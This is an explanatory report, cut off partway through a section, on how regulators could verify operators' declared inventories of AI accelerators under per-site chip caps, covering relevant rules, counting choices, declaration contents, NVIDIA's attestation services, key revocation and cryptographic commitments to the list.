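# Verifying declared accelerator inventories when a rule caps the number of AI chips per site

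## What a cap on accelerators limits and what the operator must declare

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells for data centres. Operators mount accelerators in servers, commonly eight to a server, and connect the servers with fast links to form a cluster, a group of accelerators that can work on one job. A site is the physical area that holds the servers, and the rule sets its boundary. A cap on accelerators sets a maximum number for a site, for a cluster, or for both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, gives the usual reasoning for a cap in its *Summary* of methods for verifying AI agreements. The most capable AI systems tend to be those trained at the largest scale, so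 computing power is a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

To check a cap, a regulator starts with the declared inventory, the operator's dated list of every accelerator at the site. A verifier can check the entries electronically through attestation. The verifier sends an accelerator a fresh challenge, the accelerator returns a signed statement of its identity and software state, and the verifier compares that statement with known-good values. Verifying a cap is difficult mostly because each result covers one accelerator at one moment, while the cap applies to every accelerator at the site, including any that the operator left off the list.

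### Caps, licensing thresholds and allocations

A cap prohibits an operator from having more than a set number of accelerators. A licensing threshold is a number above which the operator or its supplier needs permission. An operator far above the threshold may be acting lawfully, so a verifier has to check for a licence before concluding that there was a breach. An allocation limits the total number of accelerators that may go to a country or company, wherever they end up. Nearly all the published rules and proposals are thresholds or allocations.

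The proposal that would most directly need chip inventories is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would require every set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s to be kept in a facility that the state has declared to an international technical body and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold leaves out hobbyists. It is also based on how long training would take. At 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft would require monitoring of training runs, and two years to perform 10²⁴, above which it would ban them. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to fall, for instance to 8 H100s.

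The figure of 16 caps what an owner may hold outside monitored facilities. It does not limit the size of a declared facility, so a large data centre could stay where it is, privately owned and under monitoring. Inspectors under this treaty would therefore compare what they find with a register, while inspectors enforcing a per-site cap would also check it against a maximum.

The United States has tried to limit chip numbers through export controls, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule gave most countries outside a group of close allies a cumulative allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is the American regulatory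 measure of a chip's computing speed. An H100 scores 15,840, so the allocation came to about 49,900 H100s per country. The rule also barred a company with the broadest authorisation from placing more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, or more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) required exporters to comply with most of this from 15 May 2025, but that month the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in the regulations. In August 2026 CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations, still showed the duty to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026. The allocations no longer apply, and no verifier ever had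 to check one.

In March 2026 the press obtained a draft of a successor. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) combines reports from Reuters and Bloomberg. Shipments of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs would have received a fairly light review. Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed government-to-government assurances. The draft added on-site inspections by American officials near 200,000 chips, and above that number the host government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure. To get an exemption, buyers would have had to run software that prevents the chips from being linked into large clusters. The two agencies' reports differ on some of these details, and the draft never became official. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026),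 the White House budget office recorded the draft's withdrawal on 13 March, about a week after the first reports.

Two American rules in force contain numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of certain exports to China and Macau only if shipments of a product there do not exceed 50 per cent of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. This rule caps a flow of goods rather than the number of chips at a site, so officials can check compliance from customs records without entering a data centre.

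The rule of November 2026 is closer to a per-site cap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. The threshold applies to the computing power supplied to those customers, not to the total number of chips in the building. A data centre with 50,000 accelerators and no such customers is below the threshold, while one that rents 800 H100s to a single Chinese company is above it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can come under the requirement when their use changes. An inventory would help to check compliance with such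 a rule, but customer records would matter more.

No per-site accelerator cap appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. Individual export licences may contain one, but their terms are seldom public. Proposals aimed at particular sites tend to limit something else. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from June 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, and S&P Global (2026) describes state bills that sort data centres into tiers by megawatts of power. Whoever drafts a per-site cap can therefore still write it so that inspectors can check it.

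### Choices on which verification depends

In a hypothetical example, Site A is a data centre under a rule that allows 8,192 accelerators per site and 4,096 per cluster. Its operator declares 8,000 accelerators in 1,000 servers of eight, split into two clusters of 4,000. The site cap leaves room for another 192 accelerators, or 24 servers, and each cluster has room for 96, or 12 servers. Both margins are about 2.4 per cent of the declared number, and a few racks of undeclared servers would use them up.

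The drafter has to choose a counting unit first. A cap can count physical accelerators or it can count computing capacity, for which the common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100. The conversion runs through TPP, which Scher and colleagues define as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the numbers it multiplies. Each step counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 495 trillion steps, and 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

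A stronger accelerator with a TPP of 21,000 equals 21,000 ÷ 15,840, or about 1.33 H100-equivalents. Chips must be below that TPP to qualify for the January 2026 export policy. If Site A's 8,000 accelerators were all of this type, the site would hold about 10,606 H100-equivalents. It would comply with a cap of 8,192 accelerators, with room for 192 more, but would exceed a cap of 8,192 H100-equivalents by about 2,400, and the operator could keep only 6,179 of its chips.

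A count of accelerators is easier to check than a measure of computing power, because inspectors only have to recognise and count the accelerators. The rule must still define an accelerator, since some products join two processor dies in one package. An operator can also multiply a site's computing power without changing the count by replacing old chips with new ones. A computing measure would capture that increase, but it is harder to verify because the total depends on the model of every unit and the performance rating of every model. For exports to China, the January 2026 policy requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the ratings on a sample of chips from each shipment. Site inspectors would need something similar, or a published table of ratings that all parties accept. H100-equivalents also leave out memory. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips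 Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that 12,000,000 TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, which treats the two as interchangeable although the H200 has more and faster memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters in training but judge it less important than speed. Site A's rule counts each physical accelerator as one.

The site boundary is hard to define. If the rule defines a site as a building, an operator with 16,000 accelerators can run 8,000 in each of two neighbouring buildings. If it defines a site as everything within the operator's fence, two operators can share a campus, each with its own cap. The treaty draft treats chips in one building as a single set, so three servers with eight H100s each exceed its limit of 16. It also counts chips together when they are in separate places but work as one. The November 2026 rule likewise adds up data centres that share resources,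 balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes sites whose only connection is digital.

A functional boundary of this kind is difficult to evade by building a wall, but an operator can change it by reconfiguring a network, which leaves nothing for an inspector to see. A physical boundary therefore seems better for a site cap, with the separate cluster cap covering the links between machines. Site A's boundary is its perimeter fence, and it includes every building, storeroom and loading bay inside, whoever owns the contents.

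Site A is only 192 accelerators below the cap, so counting spares, broken units and units in transit could put it over. Suppose it also kept 25 servers in a storeroom. If spares count, the site holds 8,200 accelerators and is in breach; if they do not, it is still at 8,000. An exemption for spares would require the verifier to show that no one had plugged them in, which is much harder than counting them.

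Broken units raise the same problem more acutely, because neither a broken accelerator nor a disconnected working one responds to a challenge. If broken units were exempt, an operator could claim that any unresponsive device had failed. Scher and colleagues would count broken, defective and surplus chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction, and would bar anyone from salvaging or reselling their parts without authorisation. This rule would burden honest operators. If 2 per cent of Site A's accelerators failed in a year and waited for an official to witness their destruction, they would occupy 160 places under the cap, and replacing them would use up most of the margin. A regulator who adopts this rule ought to promise quick certification.

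A server being moved between two data centres could be missing from both sites' inventories, so an operator could evade the cap by keeping many servers nominally in transit. The treaty draft would require 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, approval before it starts, and a chance for inspectors to watch. Emergency transfers could go ahead if they are reported as soon as practicable. A simple additional rule would be to count each unit at the sending site until the receiving site signs for it, so that every unit always belongs to exactly one site. Site A follows this rule and also counts spares and broken units.

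The last choice is whether a cap binds at all times, on a reporting date, or on average over a period. A cap that binds only on 31 March is the easiest to verify but the least useful, since the operator can hold any number on 30 March. An average allows large peaks. Over a 90-day quarter, Site A could keep 8,000 accelerators for 80 days and 9,728 for the other ten and still meet an average cap of 8,192. It could lawfully use the extra hardware for a ten-day training run. To check the average, the regulator would need a reliable count for every day, which is roughly the evidence it would need for a cap that binds at all times. The stricter rule is therefore only slightly harder to verify, and a single reliable count above 8,192 on any day proves a breach. Site A's caps bind at all times, and its operator reports every quarter.

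### What a usable declaration contains

The treaty draft's register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". States would submit the first register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. This is a reasonable core, but a regime that relies on attestation would need identifiers for every chip, because a signed statement from an accelerator helps only if the verifier can find the same identifier in the register.

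For each accelerator, a declaration that supports both electronic and physical checks would need roughly the fields below. The example entries are invented.

| Field | Example at Site A | What the regulator does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier, in the form that the accelerator's signed statement contains | One unique string per accelerator | Matches attestation results with entries |
| Manufacturer, model and TPP rating | H100, 15,840 | Converts to H100-equivalents; notices a substituted model |
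| Server identifier and slot | Server 0412, slot 3 | Opens the right server and expects eight accelerators |
| Position | Hall 2, row F, rack 9 | Walks to the unit in an inspection |
| Cluster | Cluster 1 | Adds up each cluster against 4,096 |
| Status | In service, spare, broken or in transit | Knows which units should answer a challenge |
| Arrival, and departure if any | Date, sender or recipient, transfer notice | Compares with records at the other end |
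| Owner and operator | Two company names | Knows whom to ask, and who is liable |

For the site as a whole, the regulator needs a plan showing the boundary and every room, including those that the operator says contain no accelerators, because a search for undeclared units will start there. It also needs the date and hour for which the list is accurate, and a signed statement that the list is complete. Once the statement is signed, an operator who has left out 30 servers has made a false statement and cannot argue in its defense that nobody asked, although the signature adds no physical evidence.

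An inventory list goes out of date as chips arrive and leave, so the operator should keep a log of changes alongside it. The count on any later day is the last full list plus arrivals minus departures, and the regulator can check the log against transfer notices. There is some precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, where a licence exception for manufacturing and storage required companies to record the controlled items that moved into and out of each facility and to update those records at least every six months. Six months would be slow for Site A, where 24 more servers would use up the margin under the cap and an operator could install them quickly. Updating every 90 days is better, provided that transfers are reported as they happen.

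A regulator can check operators' declared totals against outside sources. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Import figures do not show where in the country the chips are, but a regulator can use them to check whether all the declarations in the country add up to the number imported. MIRI recommends that governments primarily track chips and only secondarily data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and the supply chain is easier to secure. A declaration that lists each accelerator separately fits that approach because it can be used to track each one from site to site.

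Such a list is commercially sensitive because it shows how much hardware a company has and how the company arranges it, so operators will object to providing it. The demands are still modest compared with others that governments have considered. According to Fudan University's analysis of the March 2026 draft, applicants for medium-sized purchases would probably have to disclose the purpose of the data centre, the customers who lease its capacity and even the architecture of the models, none of which is needed for a cap on numbers.

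### The four parts of Site A's claim

When Site A's operator reports compliance for the first quarter, it states that the site had no more than 8,192 accelerators. To rely on the declared inventory as evidence of this, the regulator has to accept four separate claims.

1. The listed devices are genuine: behind each of the 8,000 entries is a real accelerator of the declared model.
2. They are here, inside the fence of Site A.
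3. No others are here.
4. All of this held throughout the quarter.

An operator can use fictitious entries to hide real chips, even though each entry raises the site's declared total. Suppose the manufacturer's sales records show that the operator bought 8,000 accelerators, and 1,000 of them are running in an undeclared building. The operator can fill the gap in Site A's list with fictitious entries so that the list matches the sales records. If the cap is measured in H100-equivalents, the operator also has a motive to list a strong accelerator as a weak one. Attestation bears most directly on whether each entry is a real accelerator of the declared model.

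Checking presence guards against the same trick with real devices, because an accelerator in another town can return a valid signed statement. If 1,000 listed units were absent from Site A, the count there would fall and the cap would not be breached, but 1,000 accelerators would be somewhere no one is counting them, possibly at a site with its own cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that electronic checks can confirm presence on their own, arguing that owners could probably circumvent remote attestation if the chips' physical location remained unknown. MIRI adds that current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to fake a location.

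Attestation of the listed devices cannot show that a site complies with the cap, because it puts no limit on the number of undeclared accelerators. If *D* is the number of declared accelerators present and *U* is the number of undeclared ones, the rule requires *D* + *U* ≤ 8,192. If all 8,000 listed devices are genuine and present, the regulator knows that the site holds at least 8,000 accelerators, but must still show that *U* is no greater than 192. This margin helps a little, because the search for undeclared units can miss 24 servers without missing a breach of the cap, although even one undeclared server makes the declaration false.

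Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND and its partners on how states could verify what large numbers of AI chips are used for. They separate checking declared uses from proving that there are no undeclared uses. They then divide the latter between known data centres, whose use must be fully accounted for, and undisclosed data centres. Verifying a site cap requires only the part that covers known data centres. Hidden data centres elsewhere could defeat the purpose of a national policy, but they would not make Site A's claim untrue.

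The operator's claim covers a whole quarter, but an inspection establishes only what was on site that day. Suppose inspectors confirmed on 15 January that the 8,000 listed accelerators were genuine and on site, and a thorough search found no others. The operator could bring in 40 more servers on 16 January, run 8,320 accelerators for two months and remove the extra machines before the next visit. The quarterly claim would be false even though each check was accurate. For the days between checks, the regulator depends on evidence such as seals, cameras and logs, which show whether anything has changed since the last count.

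## What one accelerator's attestation proves

The first part of Site A's claim is that every entry in the inventory corresponds to a real accelerator of the declared model. For example, the entry for server 0412, slot 3 lists an H100. The regulator can test this entry electronically because the accelerator holds a private key, a secret number anchored in its hardware, and signs statements with it. Only a holder of the private key can produce these signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check.

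### One challenge, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for this exchange in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The device that answers is called the attester. The verifier checks the answer, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. Under a cap, the relying party is the regulator. The manufacturer usually fills two more roles. As endorser, it vouches for the device's ability to measure itself and sign, and as reference value provider, it supplies the known-good measurements.

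For the accelerator in server 0412, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once, and sends it to the server. A 256-bit nonce has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so the operator cannot have prepared a signed answer in advance.
2. The accelerator collects its measurements. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a configuration, and any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint.
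3. The accelerator signs the nonce and the measurements together. If *n* is the nonce, *m* the measurements and *k* the private key, it computes *s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that one follows the other. It returns *m*, *s* and its certificates.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier follows the certificate chain. The accelerator's own certificate links its public key to a particular device, a higher certificate vouches for that one, and the chain ends at the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier already holds.
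6. The verifier asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, applies its policy and issues a signed result.

The second step depends on a sequence that begins when the device starts. Code in read-only memory measures the first program before running it, that program measures the next, and so on. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement of it. Certificates can follow the same layered pattern. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the certificates for a network card, the ConnectX-8. Three are part of the card's device image, NVIDIA writes a fourth into protected memory during manufacturing, and the card generates more each time it boots.

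The nonce also dates the signature. If the verifier sends it at 10:00:00 and receives the answer at 10:00:04, the accelerator signed during those four seconds. The measurements may be older, because an accelerator that started three weeks ago can sign values it recorded then. Birkholz and colleagues therefore call the timing "rough" and note that a device's state can change immediately after it answers.

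Instead of using nonces, a device with a trustworthy clock can sign a timestamp, or a third party can send the same identifier to all devices at intervals. The shared identifier would spare a regulator from tracking 8,000 nonces, but it stays valid for longer and adds another party to trust. For an inventory check, a separate nonce for each accelerator seems worth the small extra effort.

A valid answer from a genuine H100 is not enough to confirm the entry for server 0412. The regulator also has to check that the identifier in the answer matches the one in the declaration. RFC 9334 gives a similar example, in which a company wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The regulator could go further and load the public keys of the 8,000 declared accelerators into the verifier, which would then reject every other device, including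 genuine ones.

### NVIDIA's attestation service and Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA runs three services for attestation. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) verifies the attestation, a second service supplies the files of reference values, called Reference Integrity Manifests, and a third reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. NVIDIA presents the result as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

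Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, combines these parts for a whole fleet. It is free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. The operator installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each server and enrols it with an access token. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide shows that enrolment also gives the agent the address from which it obtains nonces, so NVIDIA, not the regulator, chooses the nonce.

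The agent requests signed evidence from each GPU and sends it to NRAS. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and NVIDIA, write that NRAS then fetches the reference manifest, checks the signatures and certificates, compares the measurements with the manifest and returns a signed token. NVIDIA generates the manifests when it builds the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. A separate manifest covers the driver. Fleet Intelligence receives a pass or a fail, displays it on the operator's dashboard and repeats the check daily or on demand.

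The token contains much more than the pass or fail. The current version in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has 31 fields for each GPU, and these matter most to a regulator:

| Field | Value in a good result | What the regulator can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce match | True | The GPU signed after the verifier chose the nonce |
| Report signature | Verified | The holder of the private key signed, and nobody has altered the report since |
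| Certificate chain | Valid, with revocation status "good" | NVIDIA certified the key and has not withdrawn the certificate |
| Measurements | Success | The measured firmware and driver state match NVIDIA's reference values |
| Secure boot | True | The GPU is set to start only firmware that the manufacturer has signed |
| Debug state | Disabled | The GPU's debugging functions are off |
| Hardware model and device identifier | Same as in the declaration | The report concerns the listed accelerator |

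The diagrams on NVIDIA's *Architecture* page show that the agent runs on the operator's own server and reads the GPU through the operator's copy of the driver. This does little harm to attestation, because the operator can block a signed report but can't change it without breaking the signature. The agent also sends ordinary telemetry, such as temperatures and utilisation, which the GPU's signature doesn't protect, so a regulator should take the model and identifier from the attestation token and treat the rest of the agent's data as the operator's own statement.

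Operators can export an inventory report that lists GPU counts, identifiers, serial numbers and the time of the last integrity check. According to NVIDIA's *Get inventory report*, the check has six possible statuses: Verified, Unverified, Degraded, Pending, Unsupported and Unknown. Each status applies to a whole server, so at Site A a single status would cover eight accelerators. The report can also contain the results for individual GPUs, and the regulator should ask for those.

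NVIDIA can sign the exported file so the operator cannot edit it unnoticed. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* reference also describes access keys that permit only viewing the inventory or the reports, so the operator could instead give the regulator direct access. Either way, the regulator sees only the servers the operator has enrolled.

### Which accelerators support it

Attestation support depends on the chip's generation and on how the operator runs it. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was followed by Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence monitors all three generations but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, this attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode.

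Hopper GPUs support attestation for confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU works with a protected environment on the server so that the server's main operating system cannot read the data. Customers want proof of the machine's state before they send it secret data. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, trace the company's attestation system to this use on Hopper. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that Blackwell GPUs go through the same steps with the same software and produce the same kind of result. The *GPU Claims* page is partly out of date, since it still describes the architecture check as accepting only Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

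If all of Site A's accelerators are H100s, like the sample entry, Fleet Intelligence can list them but cannot attest them. The operator would probably have to run its servers in confidential-computing mode for the regulator's check, which is a much bigger request than installing an agent. Otherwise, the regulator would have to rely on physical inspection. A rule that requires only "attestation through Fleet Intelligence" would therefore exclude the H100, the chip many proposals use as their unit of account.

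Nertney and Gilson also report that NVIDIA is extending attestation to entire racks and to out-of-band checks, in which the evidence bypasses the server's main operating system. Out-of-band checks could suit a regulator because they would depend less on software the operator manages.

The situation is less certain for other manufacturers' accelerators. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes how the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card, reports signed measurements through SPDM, an industry protocol for device security. AMD also certifies attestation keys for its server processors, according to an IETF wiki page. Neither system covers AMD's Instinct GPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's accelerators.

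A regulator should ask AMD, Google and Huawei to document four things for each exact model of Instinct GPU, TPU and Ascend processor: a separate key in each device, a certificate chain that outsiders can check, reference values and a way to revoke certificates. A maker may have all four for its own use but not open them to an outside verifier. Until it opens them, the regulator has to check those accelerators by hand.

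### What a pass and a fail allow the regulator to conclude

A pass for the accelerator in server 0412 shows only that, between two known times, a device with the private key NVIDIA certified for this identifier signed a report whose measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values. If the key has never left the accelerator, the regulator can also conclude that the accelerator exists, is the declared model and was working at that time. This is good evidence against fictitious entries and strong chips listed as weak ones.

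Even 8,000 successful attestations establish only a minimum number of accelerators. An operator can leave a server out of Fleet Intelligence or remove it with a single command, and the remaining servers will still pass.

A pass does not establish the accelerator's location either. The GPU's result contains no position field, and the hall, rack and slot come from the operator's declaration. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that the user creates these zones and assigns machines to them.

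The measurements cover firmware and driver state, so they do not show whether the accelerator was training a model, serving customers or idle. Confidential computing can also let an outsider verify which code runs inside the protected environment (Aarne 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*), but checking compliance with a cap on chip numbers does not require that information.

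A successful attestation also covers only the moment of signing, so daily checks would leave gaps of almost 24 hours.

A fail proves even less than a pass. It shows only that the evidence did not satisfy at least one check, and the cause may have nothing to do with the accelerator. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a missing certificate file among the possible causes and recommends reinstalling the software to fix it. For a nonce that does not match, it advises trying again, perhaps with a different driver version. In more serious cases, it recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. The regulator therefore needs the detailed fields to distinguish failures that call for an investigation, such as a revoked certificate, from those that call for another attempt, such as a missing file.

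Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry body that writes hardware security standards, warns that one bad signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. If 0.5 per cent of Site A's accelerators failed for harmless reasons, the regulator would have 40 false alarms to investigate in each round. It would soon need a standard procedure for handling failures: repeat the challenge, check the software versions, and only then open the server.

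An accelerator that fails attestation still counts towards Site A's cap, as a broken one does. If the regulator subtracted these devices from the total, an operator near the limit could lower its count by making some of its devices fail attestation.

### Who should run the verifier

The manufacturer, the operator or the regulator can run the verifier. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents the company's own service, NRAS, as the most secure option. An honest operator can reasonably use NRAS because NVIDIA keeps it up to date. But a regulator that relies on it has to trust NVIDIA to apply the checks correctly, keep the service running and report failures by its own customers.

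Two technical features reduce the need to trust NRAS. It signs its results, and NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service says that it runs in a secure enclave, a protected environment that can itself be attested. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which the verifier proves its own state before verifying others, where a relying party wants more assurance. Using the service also reduces confidentiality, since NVIDIA collects the IP addresses and unique identities of the GPUs that use it.

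An operator's own verifier is useful for finding faulty machines, but its verdicts are weak evidence of compliance because the operator could change the policy, suppress failures or edit the results. The operator can fix most of this by giving the regulator the original signed evidence to recheck, but then the regulator doesn't need the operator's verdicts.

The regulator can run its own verifier with existing tools. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool, nvattest, describes separate commands for collecting evidence and for checking it. The regulator would send a nonce for each server, the operator would collect evidence with that nonce, and the regulator would check the file on its own computer. The regulator could also write its own policy, such as requiring secure boot to be on and debugging to be off. Because the tool accepts saved evidence, the regulator must insist on its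 own fresh nonces so that an operator can't resubmit last quarter's file.

The regulator would depend on the manufacturer even if it used another company's verification service. Intel's Trust Authority can check NVIDIA GPUs with a local verifier, but it still gets the reference manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA. The manufacturer also certifies the keys. If it certified a key that belonged to no GPU, every verifier would accept that key as belonging to a real accelerator.

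Attestation relies on the chip's maker to vouch for it, which matters most where the same company also operates the chip. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the vendor and the cloud operator are separate, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. In a Google data centre full of TPUs, Google would be vouching for the accelerators while its own count was being checked. The regulator would want some independent control, such as an audit comparing the certificates Google has issued with its production records.

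How easily an operator can hide a failed attestation also depends on how the result reaches the regulator. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the operator obtains a signed result from the verifier and presents it to the regulator. The operator cannot alter the result, but it can choose which results to present. In the background-check model, the regulator receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. To hide a failure, the operator then has to leave a challenge unanswered, which the regulator will notice.

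For Site A, the best arrangement seems to be for the regulator to control the verifier, choose the nonces, and use NRAS as a second opinion on a sample. The regulator would need some technical staff and would have to protect the evidence well, because an attacker can use the firmware versions in it to identify vulnerable machines.

### Compromised keys, revocation and re-enrolment

All these conclusions fail for any accelerator whose private key has been compromised, because a valid signature no longer shows that the accelerator produced it. Attestation requires a device to keep a secret for its whole working life, whereas secure boot requires it only to protect a public key from being overwritten (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*).

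The main remedy is for the manufacturer to revoke the certificate. Verifiers check a certificate's status through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA's verifier checks that the reply is signed and contains the right nonce, so an old "good" reply cannot pass as a new one. NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold. The nvattest tool rejects certificates on hold by default, and a regulator should keep that default.

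Revocation works only after someone discovers that a key has been compromised. Suppose a key at Site A was compromised on 10 January and NVIDIA revoked the certificate on 20 February. Every pass between those dates looked sound when the verifier issued it. If nobody can establish when the key was compromised, the regulator has to discount all passes since an inspector last physically checked that accelerator. The regulator should therefore keep the evidence and result of every challenge, so that it can later work out which conclusions depended on the key.

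If one accelerator's key leaks, only that accelerator is affected, but revoking a certificate higher in the chain invalidates every device below it. Ruiloba Portilla points out that manufacturers cannot patch flaws in hardware after production. In the worst case, all 8,000 accelerators at Site A could fail attestation on the same morning even though none had moved. The regulator would then have to rely on inspectors until the manufacturer found a solution.

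A device whose certificate has been revoked needs a new identity before it can return to electronic checking. Some designs allow for this. AMD's certificates for server processors each apply to a specific chip at a specific firmware level, so a processor with updated firmware has a different certificate, and a verifier can stop accepting the old one. This helps if the fault was in the firmware, but less if it is in the hardware. ConnectX-8 network cards have spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. If accelerators had such slots, a regulator could itself certify each declared unit during an inspection.

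A draft from the Open Compute Project, a group that develops open hardware designs, describes how a device can request a new certificate through SPDM. The draft notes a drawback in that only the new key signs the request. The signature shows that someone holds the key, but not that the key is inside the accelerator. Revocation is outside the draft's scope.

At Site A, an inspector should therefore be present for re-enrolment. The inspector would open server 0412, compare the serial number in slot 3 with the inventory and watch the accelerator generate its new key. The regulator would then record the old and new identifiers in the same entry, so that it does not count the accelerator twice.

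## Matching attestation results to the declared list

Attestation results for 8,000 accelerators are useful only if the regulator can compare them with a list that the operator can no longer change. Nuclear inspectors similarly count items such as fuel assemblies and compare their findings with the declared figures and the operator's records to find missing items, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. For accelerators, the procedure has six steps.

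1. The operator fixes the list, either by handing it over or by sending a short digest of it.
2. The regulator challenges every listed device within a short window.
3. The regulator matches the identifier in each signed answer with an entry on the list.
4. It sorts out the exceptions: devices that fail, stay silent, answer without being listed or appear twice.
5. It resolves the exceptions from records or by a visit.
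6. It records the count, with the lowest and highest totals that the evidence allows.

The worked example assumes that Site A runs its H100s in confidential-computing mode, so that all 8,000 are able to answer.

### Fixing the list before the challenge

If the operator could edit the list after seeing the attestation results, it could delete the entries for the 96 accelerators that had not answered and submit a list of 7,904 on which every device answers. The regulator would find a perfect match, although the 96 accelerators would now be undeclared.

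The simplest way to prevent this is for the operator to hand over the full list in advance. If it does not want to reveal so much so early, it can send a cryptographic commitment instead. It computes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *L*),

where *L* is the list, *r* is a long random number that the operator keeps secret for the time being, and H is a hash function of the kind that produces firmware fingerprints. The regulator receives only *c*, typically 256 bits. When the operator later reveals *L* and *r*, the regulator repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the same *c*.

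A sound commitment is hiding, meaning that *c* discloses nothing useful about the list, and binding, meaning that the operator cannot find a second list that fits the same *c*. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), estimate that finding two messages with the same *n*-bit hash by brute force takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 attempts. For 256 bits that is 2¹²⁸, far beyond any computer. Attacks on hash functions improve over time, however, and researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under the older SHA-1 function. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions so that the result stays secure if any one of them does. Each side could then choose a function it trusts.

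The random number *r* is necessary because inventory entries are easy to guess. Without it, anyone who suspected that a particular accelerator was in slot 3 of server 0412 could hash that entry and compare the result.

The regulator should supply a second random number for the operator to include in the commitment. Like the nonce in a challenge, this number shows that the operator made the commitment after receiving it, but not that anyone recounted the racks that day. An operator can also commit to 500 invented entries, and only the later checks will expose them.

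### Revealing only the entries that inspectors check

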